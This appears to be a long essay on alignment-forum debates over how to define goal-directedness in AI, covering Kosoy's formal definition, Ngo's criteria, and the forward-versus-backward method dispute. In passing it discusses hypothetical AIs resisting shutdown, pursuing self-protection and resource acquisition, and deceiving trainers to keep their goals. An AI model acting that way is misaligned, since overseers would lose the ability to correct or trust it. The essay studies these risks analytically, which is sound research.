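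The results also depend on what each class may contain. The program classified the triangle that switched balloons as an agent only after the experimenters allowed agents to change goals. With fixed goals, the devices explained its path better. The circling triangle might have counted as an agent if "complete another lap" had been a possible goal.

Another limit is that the program can only choose between two classes. On the random run, it chose the device with a probability of 0.92, even though neither class explained the run well. A model that gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would have predicted the run better than the average for either class did.

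The probability that something is an agent is also not a measure of how goal-directed it is. The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon had a probability of only about 0.00001 of being a device, a hundredth of the probability for the one that went directly to the magenta balloon. If we treat these probabilities as measures of goal-directedness, the wandering triangle was more goal-directed than the direct one, contrary to the test on competence. The comparison isn't clean, because the blue balloon was harder to reach and the run was longer. But the probability is a poor measure for that very reason, since more evidence can push the probability of an agent toward 1 without any change in the system.

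The paper's best argument for judging by behavior uses the AlphaGo network that plays well without search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. By this approach the network has a goal, although a definition that requires search would exclude it.

In an August 2021 LessWrong post, Shimi wrote that the proposal did not satisfy him as a formalization of the intentional stance, though he called it a great first step.

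### Ngo's six criteria

Ngo proposed six traits of a goal-directed system, each of them a matter of degree:

1. *Self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world.
2. *Planning*: it considers many possible sequences of behavior, including long ones.
3. *Consequentialism*: it chooses among these plans by the value of their outcomes.
4. *Scale*: its choice takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
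5. *Coherence*: its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
6. *Flexibility*: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

A chess program that searches many moves ahead shows some planning and consequentialism, but it has no self-awareness and its scale is limited to the game.

Only Ngo's definition explicitly meets the test on far-sightedness, which was expected because his criterion of scale was one of the reviewers' main sources for that test. The reviewers thought that planning and flexibility gave a system what it needs to generalize, and that planning, consequentialism and flexibility together should make it efficient. They reached no firm verdict on goals, because Ngo defines goals in terms of the system's own concepts and nobody knew how to identify those.

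The verdict on explainability is harder to accept. The reviewers called the definition satisfying on this test because planning and consequentialism together amount to internal search, which lets an observer combine a mechanical explanation with a goal-based one. But they also wrote that the definition's only real problem was its focus on how goal-directedness emerges, which makes it less useful than Dennett's for predicting behavior. Since the explainability test is about prediction, that complaint should have lowered the mark.

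Ngo replied that they had the priorities the wrong way round. He thought it more important to predict how systems that don't exist yet will behave, given how people train them, than to predict an existing system from its past behavior. He gave three reasons:

- Nobody had an artificial general intelligence to observe, so any estimate of whether one would be goal-directed had to consider how the trait might arise.
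- A system might deceive its observers, so its observed behavior is not enough.
- If people found that they had built a dangerously goal-directed system, they would need to know what had caused this in order to change the training.

Shimi agreed that the origin of goal-directedness was a fundamental problem, but thought people could solve it only after they had a definition they could check in an actual system. They should be able to use such a definition to predict roughly what a system will do from its level of goal-directedness. They could then use the system's training to help judge which levels are likely. He also denied that his preferred approach was limited to observed behavior.

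Both kinds of prediction are useful, but Ngo's list doesn't provide either by itself. The six traits describe how a system thinks. To predict whether a training method will lead to goal-directedness, one would also need a theory of which methods produce planning or coherence.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's definition is the only one of the four that is completely formal. It says that a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* (for *g* > 0) when there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

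if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ0 ‖ ζ) + K(U) + *g*.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the policy whose intelligence we want to know, and π′ is any policy we compare with it, including π itself.
- ζ is a *prior*, which gives the probability of each observation after each history of actions and observations. It represents what the system believes about the world.
- U is a utility function. Together, ζ and U make up the goal.
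- E_ζπ[U] is the expected utility of following π if the world behaves as ζ says, and E_ζπ′[U] is the same for π′.
- K is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a million zeros has a low K, but a typical string of a million coin flips doesn't.
- ζ0 is the *Solomonoff prior*, which considers every computable hypothesis about the world and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.
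- D_KL(ζ0 ‖ ζ) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far ζ is from ζ0. It is 0 if they are the same and infinite if ζ completely rules out something that ζ0 considers possible.
- *g* is the level of intelligence, also in bits.

Put simply, a policy has high intelligence if its goal is simple but no simple policy does equally well at it.

Suppose that U takes 100 bits to describe, the divergence is 50 bits, and the simplest policy that does at least as well as π takes 400 bits. Then

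*g* = 400 − 50 − 100 = 250.

Based on this goal, π's intelligence is at least 250 bits, though another goal might give a higher figure. If somebody found a 160-bit policy that did equally well, the figure for this goal would drop to 10 bits. (These numbers are illustrative and are not Kosoy's.)

The definition must account for Shah's point that any policy maximizes a utility function made to fit it. A commenter raised this with Kosoy, noting that a small wrapper program can turn any policy into a reward function that the policy maximizes. Kosoy answered that such a function is about as complicated as the policy, so it yields an intelligence of about zero.

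The following derivation, which is not Kosoy's own, shows why. Let U reward exactly the actions that π takes. A short program can recover π from U by always choosing the action that U rewards. If the program takes *c* bits, then

K(π) ≤ K(U) + *c*.

But π does at least as well as itself, so the definition also requires that

K(π) ≥ D_KL(ζ0 ‖ ζ) + K(U) + *g*.

Both can hold only if *g* ≤ *c* − D_KL(ζ0 ‖ ζ). Since the divergence is never negative, *g* is at most *c*. If the program takes 10 bits, this utility function can't give π more than 10 bits of intelligence, even if π takes a million bits to describe.

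Someone could also cheat with the prior by supposing that the system believes any departure from π leads to disaster. The divergence penalizes such beliefs because they are far from ζ0.

*g* is not necessarily small for every policy, even though "do whatever is best for U given ζ" seems to be a short description of the best policy. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, although each hypothesis in it is computable, so there may be no short program that carries out this instruction. Kosoy first thought that the short description ruined any version based on description length alone, but later realized that it doesn't for this reason.

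If no computable policy can match π's performance, *g* is infinite and Kosoy calls π "perfectly (unbounded) goal-directed". No program can reach that level, because every program matches its own performance, so its intelligence can't exceed its length.

### The proof about competence

Kosoy gave the reviewers a short proof that, if two policies have the same goal, the one with the higher *g* has the higher expected utility. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the intelligence of π₁ and π₂ for a shared ζ and U, with *g*₁ > *g*₂, and let C = D_KL(ζ0 ‖ ζ) + K(U).

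1. Every policy that does at least as well as π₁ has a complexity of at least C + *g*₁.
2. The intelligence of π₂ is less than *g*₁, so some policy π does at least as well as π₂ with a complexity below C + *g*₁.
3. By step 1, π is too simple to do as well as π₁, so its expected utility is lower than that of π₁.
4. The expected utility of π₂ is no higher than that of π, so it is lower than that of π₁.

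With C = 150, *g*₁ = 250 and *g*₂ = 100, some policy shorter than 400 bits does as well as π₂, but no policy that short does as well as π₁.

The definition completely fits the half of the competence test about efficiency, but not the whole test, as the reviewers concluded. It does badly on the other half, which says that beyond some minimum, a system's ability to achieve its goal should not matter. A chess player who tries hard and nearly always loses does little better than a very short program that makes any legal move, so by this definition the player has little intelligence with respect to winning. The reviewers argued that *g* can still increase when even the best policy has little hope of success. But this only shows that the difficulty of the world doesn't count against a system, whereas the test was about the system's own ability.

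Strong chess players also get a low *g*. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end. It would be hopelessly slow, but K ignores running time. A program's intelligence cannot exceed its length, so perfect chess has a low *g*. Kosoy proved that a player who has the same goal and does worse at it cannot have a higher *g*.

Kosoy's original version handles this better. It also counts the time and memory needed to run a policy and to prepare it, for example by training. Recognizing checkmate takes little computation, but finding the moves that lead to it takes much more, so a good chess player can score highly. The reviewers scored the simpler version.

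The reviewers were probably too harsh about explainability. They expected a policy that is easy to explain by its goal to have a short description, and they observed that nothing stops a policy from becoming more complicated as *g* rises. But their test compares explanations by goals with mechanical ones. Under Kosoy's definition, the shortest description of the policy is at least *g* bits longer than the combined descriptions of the utility function and the prior, so the advantage of describing the goal grows with *g*. That meets one of the test's two requirements. The other, precision, remains a problem because the policy may not be the best one for its goal unless *g* is infinite, so we can't predict exactly what the system will do from its goal.

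### How the reviewers chose two winners

The reviewers named the utility version of the intentional stance and Kosoy's definition as particularly promising, but neither choice follows from the verdicts. The utility version had a verdict on only one test. Kosoy's definition had an unclear result on explainability and no verdict on far-sightedness, while Ngo's had four favorable verdicts and one undecided.

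The reviewers' lenient treatment of far-sightedness helped the winning definitions. They excused Dennett because writers outside alignment rarely care about long timescales, and noted without comment that Kosoy didn't mention them. Taken literally, the test requires timescales to grow with goal-directedness, so only Ngo's definition would pass. One could repair Kosoy's, because her utility functions add up rewards over time and discount later ones. If each step counts 99 percent as much as the one before, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value, but at 50 percent it is worth practically nothing. However, under the current formula, a smaller discount doesn't by itself raise *g*.

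No definition failed outright, although the reviewers had designed the tests to "falsify" proposals. They didn't try the tests on a definition that people had already rejected, such as "maximizes some utility function", which would have failed the test on goals, so it is hard to tell whether all four definitions are good or the tests are too easy to pass.

Each winning definition was an attempt at mathematical precision. The reviewers had called the lack of it the main issue with Dennett's account, and it is sensible to want, since nobody can apply "better explained" consistently without knowing what "better" means. But mathematical precision was not one of the five tests, and the utility version didn't have it yet either, because nobody had settled how to measure the simplicity of an explanation.

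## The dispute over whether a definition should fit intuitions or risk arguments

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had commented on drafts of the 2021 review, objected to its method within a day of its publication. He wasn't convinced that a definition should fit what people seemed to be saying in the literature. He wanted to look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, and wrote that if there is none, those arguments are wrong.

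The two methods can lead to different judgments of the same proposal. Suppose someone defines a goal-directed system as one that would act to stop people from switching it off. This definition fits intuitions badly because it excludes a thirsty rat that presses a lever for water, a case neuroscientists treat as clearly goal-directed. Kokotajlo could accept it anyway, because the risk arguments are about resistance to being switched off.

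A definition makes the risk arguments work only if the danger follows from it and there is some reason to think that people will build systems that meet it. His method needs the second condition as a safeguard, but he didn't mention it. If "goal-directed" simply meant "likely to cause a catastrophe", the argument from goal-directedness to catastrophe would be valid, but worthless without a separate reason to expect such systems.

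Kokotajlo also asked why the review had left out what he called the obvious definition. His model case was a system that explicitly represents a possible future and follows a plan that it chose from a range of plans because it seemed effective at bringing that future about. By his definition, anything "relevantly similar" to the model case is goal-directed. He liked this wording because people have to say why they want to know before they can say which similarities are relevant. Shimi thought the definition resembled Dennett's, with predictability as the measure of similarity. Kokotajlo agreed that they were close, but noted that Dennett's version rules out considering the system's internal structure.

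### Shah's doubt and Shimi's bet

Shah had a similar complaint. He made the review the headline item in issue 135 of his *Alignment Newsletter* (2018 onward), titled "Five properties of goal-directed systems". He wrote that searching for definitions with those properties might be a useful research strategy, but that he would choose the definition that makes the AI risk argument work best.

Shah's doubts, which he had already raised in his comment on the draft, centered on explainability. He gave his reason in a comment on another post about the intentional stance. A fundamental part of the argument for AI risk is that an AI will behave in a new way once people deploy it, and that this will cause human extinction. People usually explain the new behavior by saying that the AI has the wrong goal. Shah thought that if having a goal only means that the intentional stance predicts the system reliably,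 then AI risk was never really about agency. Past success at predicting a system doesn't explain why the same method should keep working in a situation nobody has observed.

The review had replied to Shah that systems that are easy to explain by their goals behave in ways that fit basic human intuitions, so our intuitions about scenarios with such systems are better calibrated. It concluded that we should give those scenarios more credence. This reply is weak because it concerns how much to trust a forecast, and people formed these intuitions by dealing with other people and animals. The intuitions have been tested least on superintelligent AI in unfamiliar situations.

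Shimi agreed with Kokotajlo that the purpose of the research was to make sense of the risk arguments, but he thought it would be extremely hard to prove that no property makes them work. He preferred to start with the cluster of similar concepts that people seem to refer to when they invoke goal-directedness. If researchers could formalize that cluster in a way that satisfied most people, they could then check whether the arguments work with the result. Shimi would consider the problem solved if they did, and would take it as strong evidence that the arguments don't work in general if they didn't. He described this as a bet that how the arguments fare with this cluster is representative of how they fare under any definition.

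The first half of the plan is sound, because one definition that supports the arguments is enough, but the review's own findings cast doubt on the second half. Nearly all alignment writers connect goal-directedness with long-term consequences, while Dennett and the neuroscientists do not. If the formal definition followed the neuroscientists, the rat at the lever would be a central case. An argument that goal-directed systems try to gain power over the world would fail for the rat, but that failure would not be evidence about an AI that plans decades ahead. Shimi could reduce this problem by drawing the cluster only from writing about AI risk, but then he would be close to Kokotajlo's method.

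Kokotajlo found the reply fairly satisfying, but he still thought that trying to find a concept that makes the arguments work was a better way to show that none exists. Even if the arguments failed for Shimi's concept, Kokotajlo probably wouldn't be fully satisfied until someone had tried hard to rescue them. That seems right, because failed attempts to rescue the arguments are better evidence than the failure of a definition that nobody designed to make them work.

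Shimi predicted that the risk arguments work for some definition close to the cluster, so the two were not arguing about whether AI is dangerous. He was much less sure what a less goal-directed system would be like, or whether it could compete with a goal-directed one.

### "Against the Backward Approach"

Kokotajlo's comment prompted Shimi to write a separate post, *Against the Backward Approach to Goal-Directedness*, on 19 January 2021. He distinguished the *forward approach*, starting from intuitions about goal-directedness and trying to formalize them, from the *backward approach*, starting from the arguments about AI risk and working out what property they need. After reading Shah's posts, he had planned to do both and expected them to converge. He had since given up the backward approach, but until then had never written down why.

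To show what was wrong with it, he tried it on *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper by Stephen Omohundro. The paper argues that an AI with almost any goal will have reasons to pursue certain other aims, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. Alignment writers call these *convergent instrumental subgoals*. Shimi reasoned as follows:

1. Omohundro's definition of an AI already includes having goals, so his arguments depend on goal-directedness.
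2. The first subgoal is self-improvement. The argument for it relies on the idea that a goal-directed system will do things that clearly improve its ability to reach its goal.
3. The second subgoal is rationality. The argument again relies on the idea that a goal-directed system tries to get better at accomplishing its goals.
4. The same is true of the paper's other subgoals and of every argument about AI risk that Shimi knew of that uses goal-directedness.
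5. The property behind the arguments is therefore the same one that the forward approach is trying to formalize, so researchers should work on the intuitions.

The last step doesn't follow. If both approaches lead to the same property, that is no reason to prefer one of them. The fourth step also generalizes broadly from two subgoals in one paper.

The second step, from "tries to win" to "will improve itself", seems to need a different property from the one that fits intuitions. Shah's minimax program, a standard example of a system that intuitively tries to win, adapts when the rules change. But it never tries to improve its own ability to play, because changing itself is not among its options. Omohundro's argument needs a system that considers a much wider range of actions and probably also understands that its own abilities affect the outcome. That understanding is close to Ngo's criterion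 of self-awareness, which the review had left out of its tests. Someone who worked backward from Omohundro's argument would have had a reason to keep it.

Shimi proposed that researchers first write a definition, then test it against philosophical intuitions, and finally against the risk arguments. He admitted that some quite different concept might tie the arguments together, but said he was betting on goal-directedness as the best lead available.

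Kokotajlo worried that the middle step might rule out definitions that work for the risk arguments. He thought intuitions should guide the search for a definition without being a test it had to pass. Shimi agreed that a definition could drop some of the intuitions and still be "totally fine" if it applied to the risk arguments. Shimi had described Shah's position as the same sequence with more weight on the last step, and Shah accepted that description. He suspected that Kokotajlo, too, cared only about what the research should produce and wasn't making a claim about how to organize it.

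By the end of the discussion, all three accepted that a definition should be judged by its use in the risk arguments. They disagreed mostly about how promising the intuitions were as a starting point, which is a much smaller dispute than the title of Shimi's post suggests.

### Ngo on tables and democracy

The first of Ngo's two answers was that the approaches are hardly distinct, since the forward approach has to start from somebody's intuitions about something. If researchers use only intuitions about human goals, they will probably miss important ideas. If they also use intuitions about extreme cases such as superintelligences, their method is much the same as the backward approach.

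His second answer was that Shimi was looking for something that may not exist. He agreed that the backward approach would fail to find a single fundamental property, but he called the search for one "bad philosophy". There is no formal definition of a table or of democracy, and philosophers have spent centuries trying to formalize knowledge and morality. He saw no reason to expect more success with agency. In another forum thread, a commenter compared clarifying goal-directed behavior to clarifying chairs, which might be worth doing, but only for someone in "a pretty weird epistemic state".

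Ngo recommended treating a complex concept as a loose cluster of traits, working out which of them are most useful to include and how they interact, and then doing the same for each trait. Philosophers call the deliberate design of concepts for a purpose *conceptual engineering*. For agency, he proposed four steps:

1. Accept that people could build general AI systems that are dangerous in a way that intuitively involves something like agency.
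2. Note that these systems would have some kinds of thinking in common, such as making long-term plans and pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals.
3. Identify the traits that contribute a lot to the danger but little to the systems' capabilities.
4. Design training that prevents some of those traits from arising.

The third step gives this program a practical aim that the review lacked. Removing a delivery robot's ability to plan routes would make it less useful, but removing a tendency to plan around its own shutdown would barely affect its deliveries. A definition that combines both traits in one score can't be used to decide which one to remove.

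Ngo's comparison with tables is less persuasive as a reason to give up on precision. People don't need a formal definition of a table because they can look at one and little depends on borderline cases. An engineer deciding whether a trained system is dangerous has neither advantage. One reader of the review argued that precision matters less to someone who treats goal-directedness simply as a useful category for predicting certain systems. Shimi agreed that practical use removes some of the philosophical quibbles, but he thought that it still requires a fairly concrete definition and that nobody was close to having one.

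Shimi conceded much more in his reply to Ngo. He wrote that the distinction between forward and backward had felt "shakier by the day" and that Ngo's comment had led him to abandon it. He still believed in a core concept, close to human goal-directedness, that could be adapted to different uses. He modeled this approach on a computer scientist's work on knowledge and causation, which he knew well. According to an interview that Shimi quoted, this researcher formalizes a core idea and then adjusts it to the problem at hand, even if the result looks odd beside ordinary language. Shimi thought that finding the core first would be more efficient than aiming at the AI version from the start. He placed the field at Ngo's third step, without enough understanding of the dangerous traits to attempt the fourth.

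### Definitions and training

In the comments under the review, Ngo and Shimi had also argued about whether a definition should help predict which training methods produce goal-directed systems. Shimi thought they still disagreed about whether to define goal-directedness first and then study how it arises, or to define it by the kinds of training that produce similar properties and risks.

Ngo found both approaches incomplete. He wrote that in practice, researchers start with a tentative definition, find examples and counterexamples, adjust it, and repeat. He wanted the examples to be systems that people could build, not thought experiments like the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules.

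Shimi defended his order by pointing to deception. If researchers had a definition they could check by examining a system's internals, they might keep goal-directedness low throughout training and so avoid producing a deceptive system. Ngo accepted that his original contrast, between predicting from training and predicting from past behavior, had left out this kind of inspection. He still thought his objection applied to the intentional stance, which does not use a system's internals. That is a fair criticism of the review, which favored a version of the intentional stance that nobody had shown how to check by examining internals.

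### The reversal of August 2021

Nearly seven months later, Shimi withdrew his case against the backward approach. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (August 2021), he noted that his claim that work on goal-directedness should not start from the concept's uses contradicted his claim that clarifying a concept should always start from its uses. "In summary, I was wrong," he wrote about the first claim. He credited John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, with "pushing hard on the importance of starting at the applications".

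Shimi answered his earlier argument by listing four applications and working out what each requires of a definition.

Without convergent subgoals such as protecting itself, even a very capable AI would let people shut it down. Shimi therefore wanted a definition under which only highly goal-directed systems would have such subgoals, though some might lack them. He planned to list systems with and without each subgoal and look for what each group had in common. He also planned to look for a condition that policies must meet for Alex Turner's theorems about power-seeking to hold.

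Writers often use an *optimal policy*, one that achieves a goal as well as possible, to represent an AI with a goal. Optimal policies simplify the mathematics, but nobody can build one for a complicated task, and even AlphaGo doesn't play perfectly. They can also differ greatly from merely competent policies, because they may exploit details that only an exhaustive search would find. Shimi worried that researchers who rely on them might waste time on problems that only optimal policies have, or might expect a problem to appear only at optimality when it will appear much earlier. He wanted to replace optimality with goal-directedness plus a separate assumption about competence. The definition of goal-directedness must then cover the competent systems that people actually build, and also an average chess player who is trying to win, without covering every policy.

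*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on inner alignment, calls trained models that run their own search *mesa-optimizers*. Shimi thought that this term confused people and left out dangerous models without an explicit goal or search. He wanted a definition of goal-directedness that included all mesa-optimizers, and he wanted the paper's arguments about risk to apply to every system that met it.

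Paul Christiano and Shah had both suggested that approval-directed systems are less goal-directed than pure maximizers. Shimi shared this intuition but couldn't make a convincing argument for it, so he adopted the constraint that such systems should have low goal-directedness, or at least lower than maximizers.

The first and third applications limit a definition from opposite sides. To see how, treat goal-directedness as all or nothing and consider only trained systems. Let S be the systems with convergent subgoals, M the mesa-optimizers, G the goal-directed systems, and R the systems to which the arguments in *Risks from Learned Optimization* apply. In this notation, which is not Shimi's, his constraints are

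S ⊆ G, M ⊆ G and G ⊆ R.

The first two constraints prevent G from being too small, and the third prevents it from being too large. None of them requires the definition to sound natural. Together they imply that S ⊆ R, which means that the paper's arguments apply to every trained system with convergent subgoals. Researchers could investigate that claim without a definition of goal-directedness. If they found a trained system with such subgoals to which the arguments didn't apply, no definition could satisfy all of Shimi's constraints.

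The constraints don't fit together perfectly. One problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is that a model might deceive its trainers to keep them from changing its goal. Protecting one's goal is usually counted as a convergent subgoal, so if every goal-directed system had this problem, goal-directedness would be sufficient for at least one convergent subgoal. Shimi had said that it need not be sufficient for any. He could avoid the conflict by requiring only that the problem could arise.

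The fourth constraint is the least secure. After Shah's concession about approval-directed systems, Shah's remaining beliefs fit only Shimi's weaker wording, that such systems are less goal-directed than maximizers. The constraint is also an intuition. Shimi could not derive it from an argument and so listed it among the applications, which supports Ngo's view that the two approaches were never really separate.

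Shimi thought his refusal to start from applications had slowed him down. He had gone off on tangents without a way to check whether they were relevant, and he had missed research directions that even a quick look at the applications would have suggested.

LessWrong lists one later review of the post, a single sentence in which a reader asks for a retrospective on Shimi's old work on goals. Shimi replied that he could probably write one and asked what would be of interest. The reader wanted to know what Shimi had done right and wrong in his methods, and what advice he would give his earlier self. The thread ends there, with no assessment of the four applications.

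### What remains of the five tests

Shimi did not return to the five tests in the August post, and he never said they were mistaken. But they came from the forward approach, and after the reversal each test needs some support from the applications, not just an intuition that appears often in the literature. The tests differ a good deal in how much of that support they have.

| Test | Support from the four applications |
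|---|---|
| What goals are | Strong, because a category that includes every policy is useless |
| Explainability | None directly |
| Generalization | Some, because *Risks from Learned Optimization* warns of models that pursue the wrong goal capably in new situations |
| Far-sightedness | Some, because gathering resources pays off only later |
| Competence | Strong for the idea that a weak player can have a goal, none for the idea that efficiency rises with goal-directedness |

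The second application even counts against the efficiency requirement, since Shimi wanted to treat competence as a separate assumption. He suspected that the trouble with optimal policies came from "an obsession with competence".

The review favored the utility version of the intentional stance, which is built on explainability, and Kosoy's definition, which stood out for efficiency. None of the four applications supports requiring explainability or efficiency.

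## Later work that used the 2021 review

Inbound links are the easiest way to find work that used the 2021 review. As of January 2026, LessWrong listed about 19, the latest from April 2024. The list for *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the first of Shah's posts, was longer and more recent. It had 38 entries as of 26 August 2026, or 34 without duplicates.

However, only nine of the 34 links to Shah's post came after the review, so since January 2021 the review has received about twice as many links as Shah's post. But the review received none between April 2024 and January 2026, while Shah's post received one in December 2025 and another in February 2026.

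The totals include passing mentions, such as a link to Shah's post in an open thread about how people feel about LessWrong, and summaries, such as the item in Shah's newsletter. Few authors clearly used the review, in the sense of keeping, changing or rejecting at least one of its tests.

The lists also leave out papers published outside the forums, and they can't show what an author learned from a conversation or from comments on a private draft. They can even miss forum posts. Shimi's March 2021 follow-up names the review and takes three measures from it, but it is not among the 19.

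### Two adaptations in March 2021

The two clearest uses of the tests appeared in March 2021. Mark Xu's *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, published on 9 March, adapted them to a system's internal mechanisms. Xu did the research at MIRI under Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Shimi's *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, published on 11 March, turned the tests into formulas about a system's complete behavior. It was a rewrite of a post that Shimi had first called a definition.

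| Test | Mark Xu | Shimi |
|---|---|---|
| What goals are | The part of the system that holds its goals should be fairly compact | A goal is a set of states to reach, and its shortest program can't be longer than the system's |
| Explainability | Calling the system goal-directed should help predict its internal structure | A policy trained toward the goal should predict the system's actions |
| Generalization | The system's optimization process should be able to achieve the goal in many environments | The system should usually reach the goal, with less credit if random moves would reach it too |
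| Far-sightedness | Dropped | Dropped |
| Competence | The system should pursue the goal efficiently | The system should take few more steps than the best policy |

Xu took the five tests from Shah's newsletter summary and added the word "behavioral" to them, as if they applied only to behavioral definitions. The reviewers had also applied them to Ngo's structural definition. Shah's summary also left out the half of the fifth test about needing only a minimal ability to achieve the goal. Xu partly restored this by requiring "some minimum level of competence" in his own account of behavioral goal-directedness.

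His comparison with automata shows why he wanted two versions. A deterministic automaton may need far more states than an equivalent nondeterministic one. A standard example is the set of strings of a's and b's whose tenth letter from the end is an "a". A nondeterministic automaton can recognize them with 11 states, because it can guess which "a" is tenth from the end and then count the nine letters after it. A deterministic automaton has to keep track of the last ten letters, which takes 1,024 states.

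Xu would call any machine that recognizes these strings *behaviorally* nondeterministic, because a nondeterministic description of what it does is simpler. If the machine has 1,024 states and no choices, it is still *mechanistically* deterministic. Likewise, a system could be goal-directed in one sense and not in the other. The behavioral sense is close to the compression version of Fernandez's idea.

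The change of subject weakens two of the tests. The original explainability test compared goal-based explanations with mechanical ones, but in Xu's version the goal helps predict the mechanism, so the two no longer compete. His requirement that goals be compact also allows some goals that Shah wanted to exclude, such as "pick actions that start with the letter A", which a program can store in very little space.

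Shimi's rule about goals does better here. It defines a goal as a set of states, so a goal can't depend on what actions are called. It also says a goal can't be more complicated than the system, so nobody can invent one by recording where the system ends up. But a set of states is a narrow idea of a goal, as Shimi admitted. It doesn't easily cover goals about what happens over time, such as Ngo's example of the book.

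### Shimi's formulas and Wentworth's objection

For each possible goal, Shimi calculated four numbers, which he called the system's *focus* on that goal. One is the complexity of the goal, and the others come from the review:

- *Generalization* is an average over all the environments and starting points from which the goal is reachable. The system gets 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, minus a correction for how quickly a system moving at random would get there.
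- *Efficiency* is the number of steps the best policy needs, divided by the number the system takes. The triangle in *Agents and Devices* that took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would do would get 36/66, or about 0.55, for that run.
- *Explainability* is how closely the system's actions match those favored by a policy trained toward the goal. That policy need not be the best one, but it has to do better than random by some factor.

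The correction in the first formula fixes a fault in Shimi's 2020 measure, which counted every system as fully focused on a goal that included every state. Both a system and random movement always reach such a goal, so the score under the new formula should be close to zero. Shimi did not know how to set the correction exactly, or how much better than random the trained policy should be.

He also measured how well a simple mechanical model could predict the system, so that one could subtract that score from the goal's score. This follows the second test more closely than Xu's version does. A goal and a mechanical model might both predict a thermostat well, in which case describing it by a goal adds little.

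In the comments, John Wentworth objected to the title. A *sufficient statistic* summarizes everything in the data that is relevant to a question. For example, the number of heads in 100 flips is sufficient for estimating a coin's bias, because the order of the flips adds nothing. Shimi had given reasons to think that his numbers were relevant to goal-directedness, but he had not argued that nothing else was.

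Wentworth's second, more serious objection was that the formula for explainability uses the values that the trained policy assigns to actions, and adding the same amount to every value changes the result without changing the goal. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose the best action is worth 10 and the system picks one worth 8, which falls short by 20 percent. If we add 90 to both values, the policy still prefers the same action by the same margin, but the system now falls short by only 2 percent.

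Wentworth argued that if several formulas fit an intuition equally well but give different answers, nobody has understood the intuition well enough to measure it. Each formula would then be only a proxy, and would fail once someone optimized for it. After a private conversation, Shimi agreed. He compared the arguments for a measure to a set of equations, and wrote that it is misleading to call a formula *the* solution if the equations have many solutions. He began looking for arguments about generalization, explainability and efficiency that would leave only one formula for each property.

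The objection also applies to the review. Its tests don't specify how to measure generalization and efficiency, so many incompatible formulas would satisfy them. The tests can rule out some definitions but can't determine which of the rest to use. A few months after making his criticism, Wentworth helped persuade Shimi to start from the applications of the concept, which offered another way to narrow the choice of definition.

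Another commenter couldn't see how the numbers related to safety, and was willing to call every AI agent goal-directed because people build such agents to help them pursue their own goals. Shimi answered that the pattern of numbers across all goals could be informative. For example, he thought a system with a generalization score twice as high for one goal as for any other was more at risk of the problems Shah had described.

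Neither Xu nor Shimi scored his proposal on the tests. Both had built their proposals from the tests, so they would have learned little from a score. The reviewers had designed the tests to reject bad definitions, and they can only do that for definitions written on other grounds.

### Why both dropped far-sightedness

Shimi mentioned in passing that he was leaving out far-sightedness. The reason Xu gave for leaving it out was that far-sighted systems are more dangerous than near-sighted ones but not more goal-directed. He added that the difference between their mechanisms can be "as small as a single discount parameter", which sets how much less a system values later rewards.

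His conclusion fits the neuroscientists' use of the term. The remark about the discount parameter is a weaker argument, because a tiny change to a mechanism can make a fundamental difference. For example, reversing one sign in a chess program could make it choose losing moves.

Xu's post ends with conjectures about how the behavioral and mechanistic versions are related. The main one is that a behaviorally goal-directed system will also be mechanistically goal-directed, at least if its goals are complicated enough and its environments diverse enough. He didn't claim to know whether this is true. A program that solves mazes, for example, may search systematically or rely on good rules of thumb, and Xu asked how much a system could achieve with rules of thumb alone. If the conjecture holds for advanced AI, the dispute between Shimi and Ngo over which kind of definition to use matters much less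 in practice.

### Koch's return to Dennett and Rogers's series

In *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (August 2021), Jack Koch explained that Dennett had separated the same two questions. The first is whether people's behavior contains a real pattern that an observer can describe by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. The second is whether a similar pattern in the brain produces that behavior. Dennett thought that the answer to the first was beyond doubt yes, that research still had to settle the second, and that many people confused the two.

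Koch had used the idea of the intentional stance for some time before he decided to read Dennett's own writing on it. His post summarizes a chapter of Dennett's book and draws lessons for AI safety. Shimi commented on a draft, and Koch credits him with the explanation that most things people make are predictable from both the design stance and the intentional stance because people tend to design things with purposes in mind. Koch's summary adds detail on two points where the reviewers had found Dennett vague, but it does not use the five tests.

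The reviewers had complained that Dennett doesn't say what a goal is. Koch reports Dennett's rules for ascribing desires. Under these rules, we first ascribe the desires a system ought to have, which for people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. We then add desires for whatever the system believes is good for it, and for the best means to its other ends. These rules work well for people because we already know roughly what people want. Nobody knows what a newly trained AI system "ought" to want, so the rules don't resolve the reviewers' complaint for the systems that matter most for alignment.

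They had also complained that "better explained" is unclear. In Koch's summary, the pattern of beliefs and desires predicts behavior unusually well for how simple it is. This standard involves weighing accuracy against simplicity, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Dennett imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict human society particle by particle, without ascribing beliefs to anyone. The intentional stance would not make their predictions more accurate, but without it they would miss a real pattern.

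Koch concluded that people should ask how much sense it makes to consider a particular system an agent, given the information available, instead of arguing about whether AI systems will "be agents". Like the review, this treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, but it makes the degree depend on what the observer knows. Shah's objection that the intentional stance can't support the argument for AI risk comes from the comments on Koch's post.

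Morgan Rogers published five posts on goal-directedness between January and August 2022, beginning with *Goal-directedness: my baseline beliefs*. LessWrong estimates their total reading time at 91 minutes, nearly three times that of the review. The titles of the other four name subjects that the review had left unsettled: explanations, a system's limited knowledge and inaccurate beliefs, and complexity (in two posts). The five posts have seven comments in total, with none on the last two, while the review has 21.

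### A measure for trained policies

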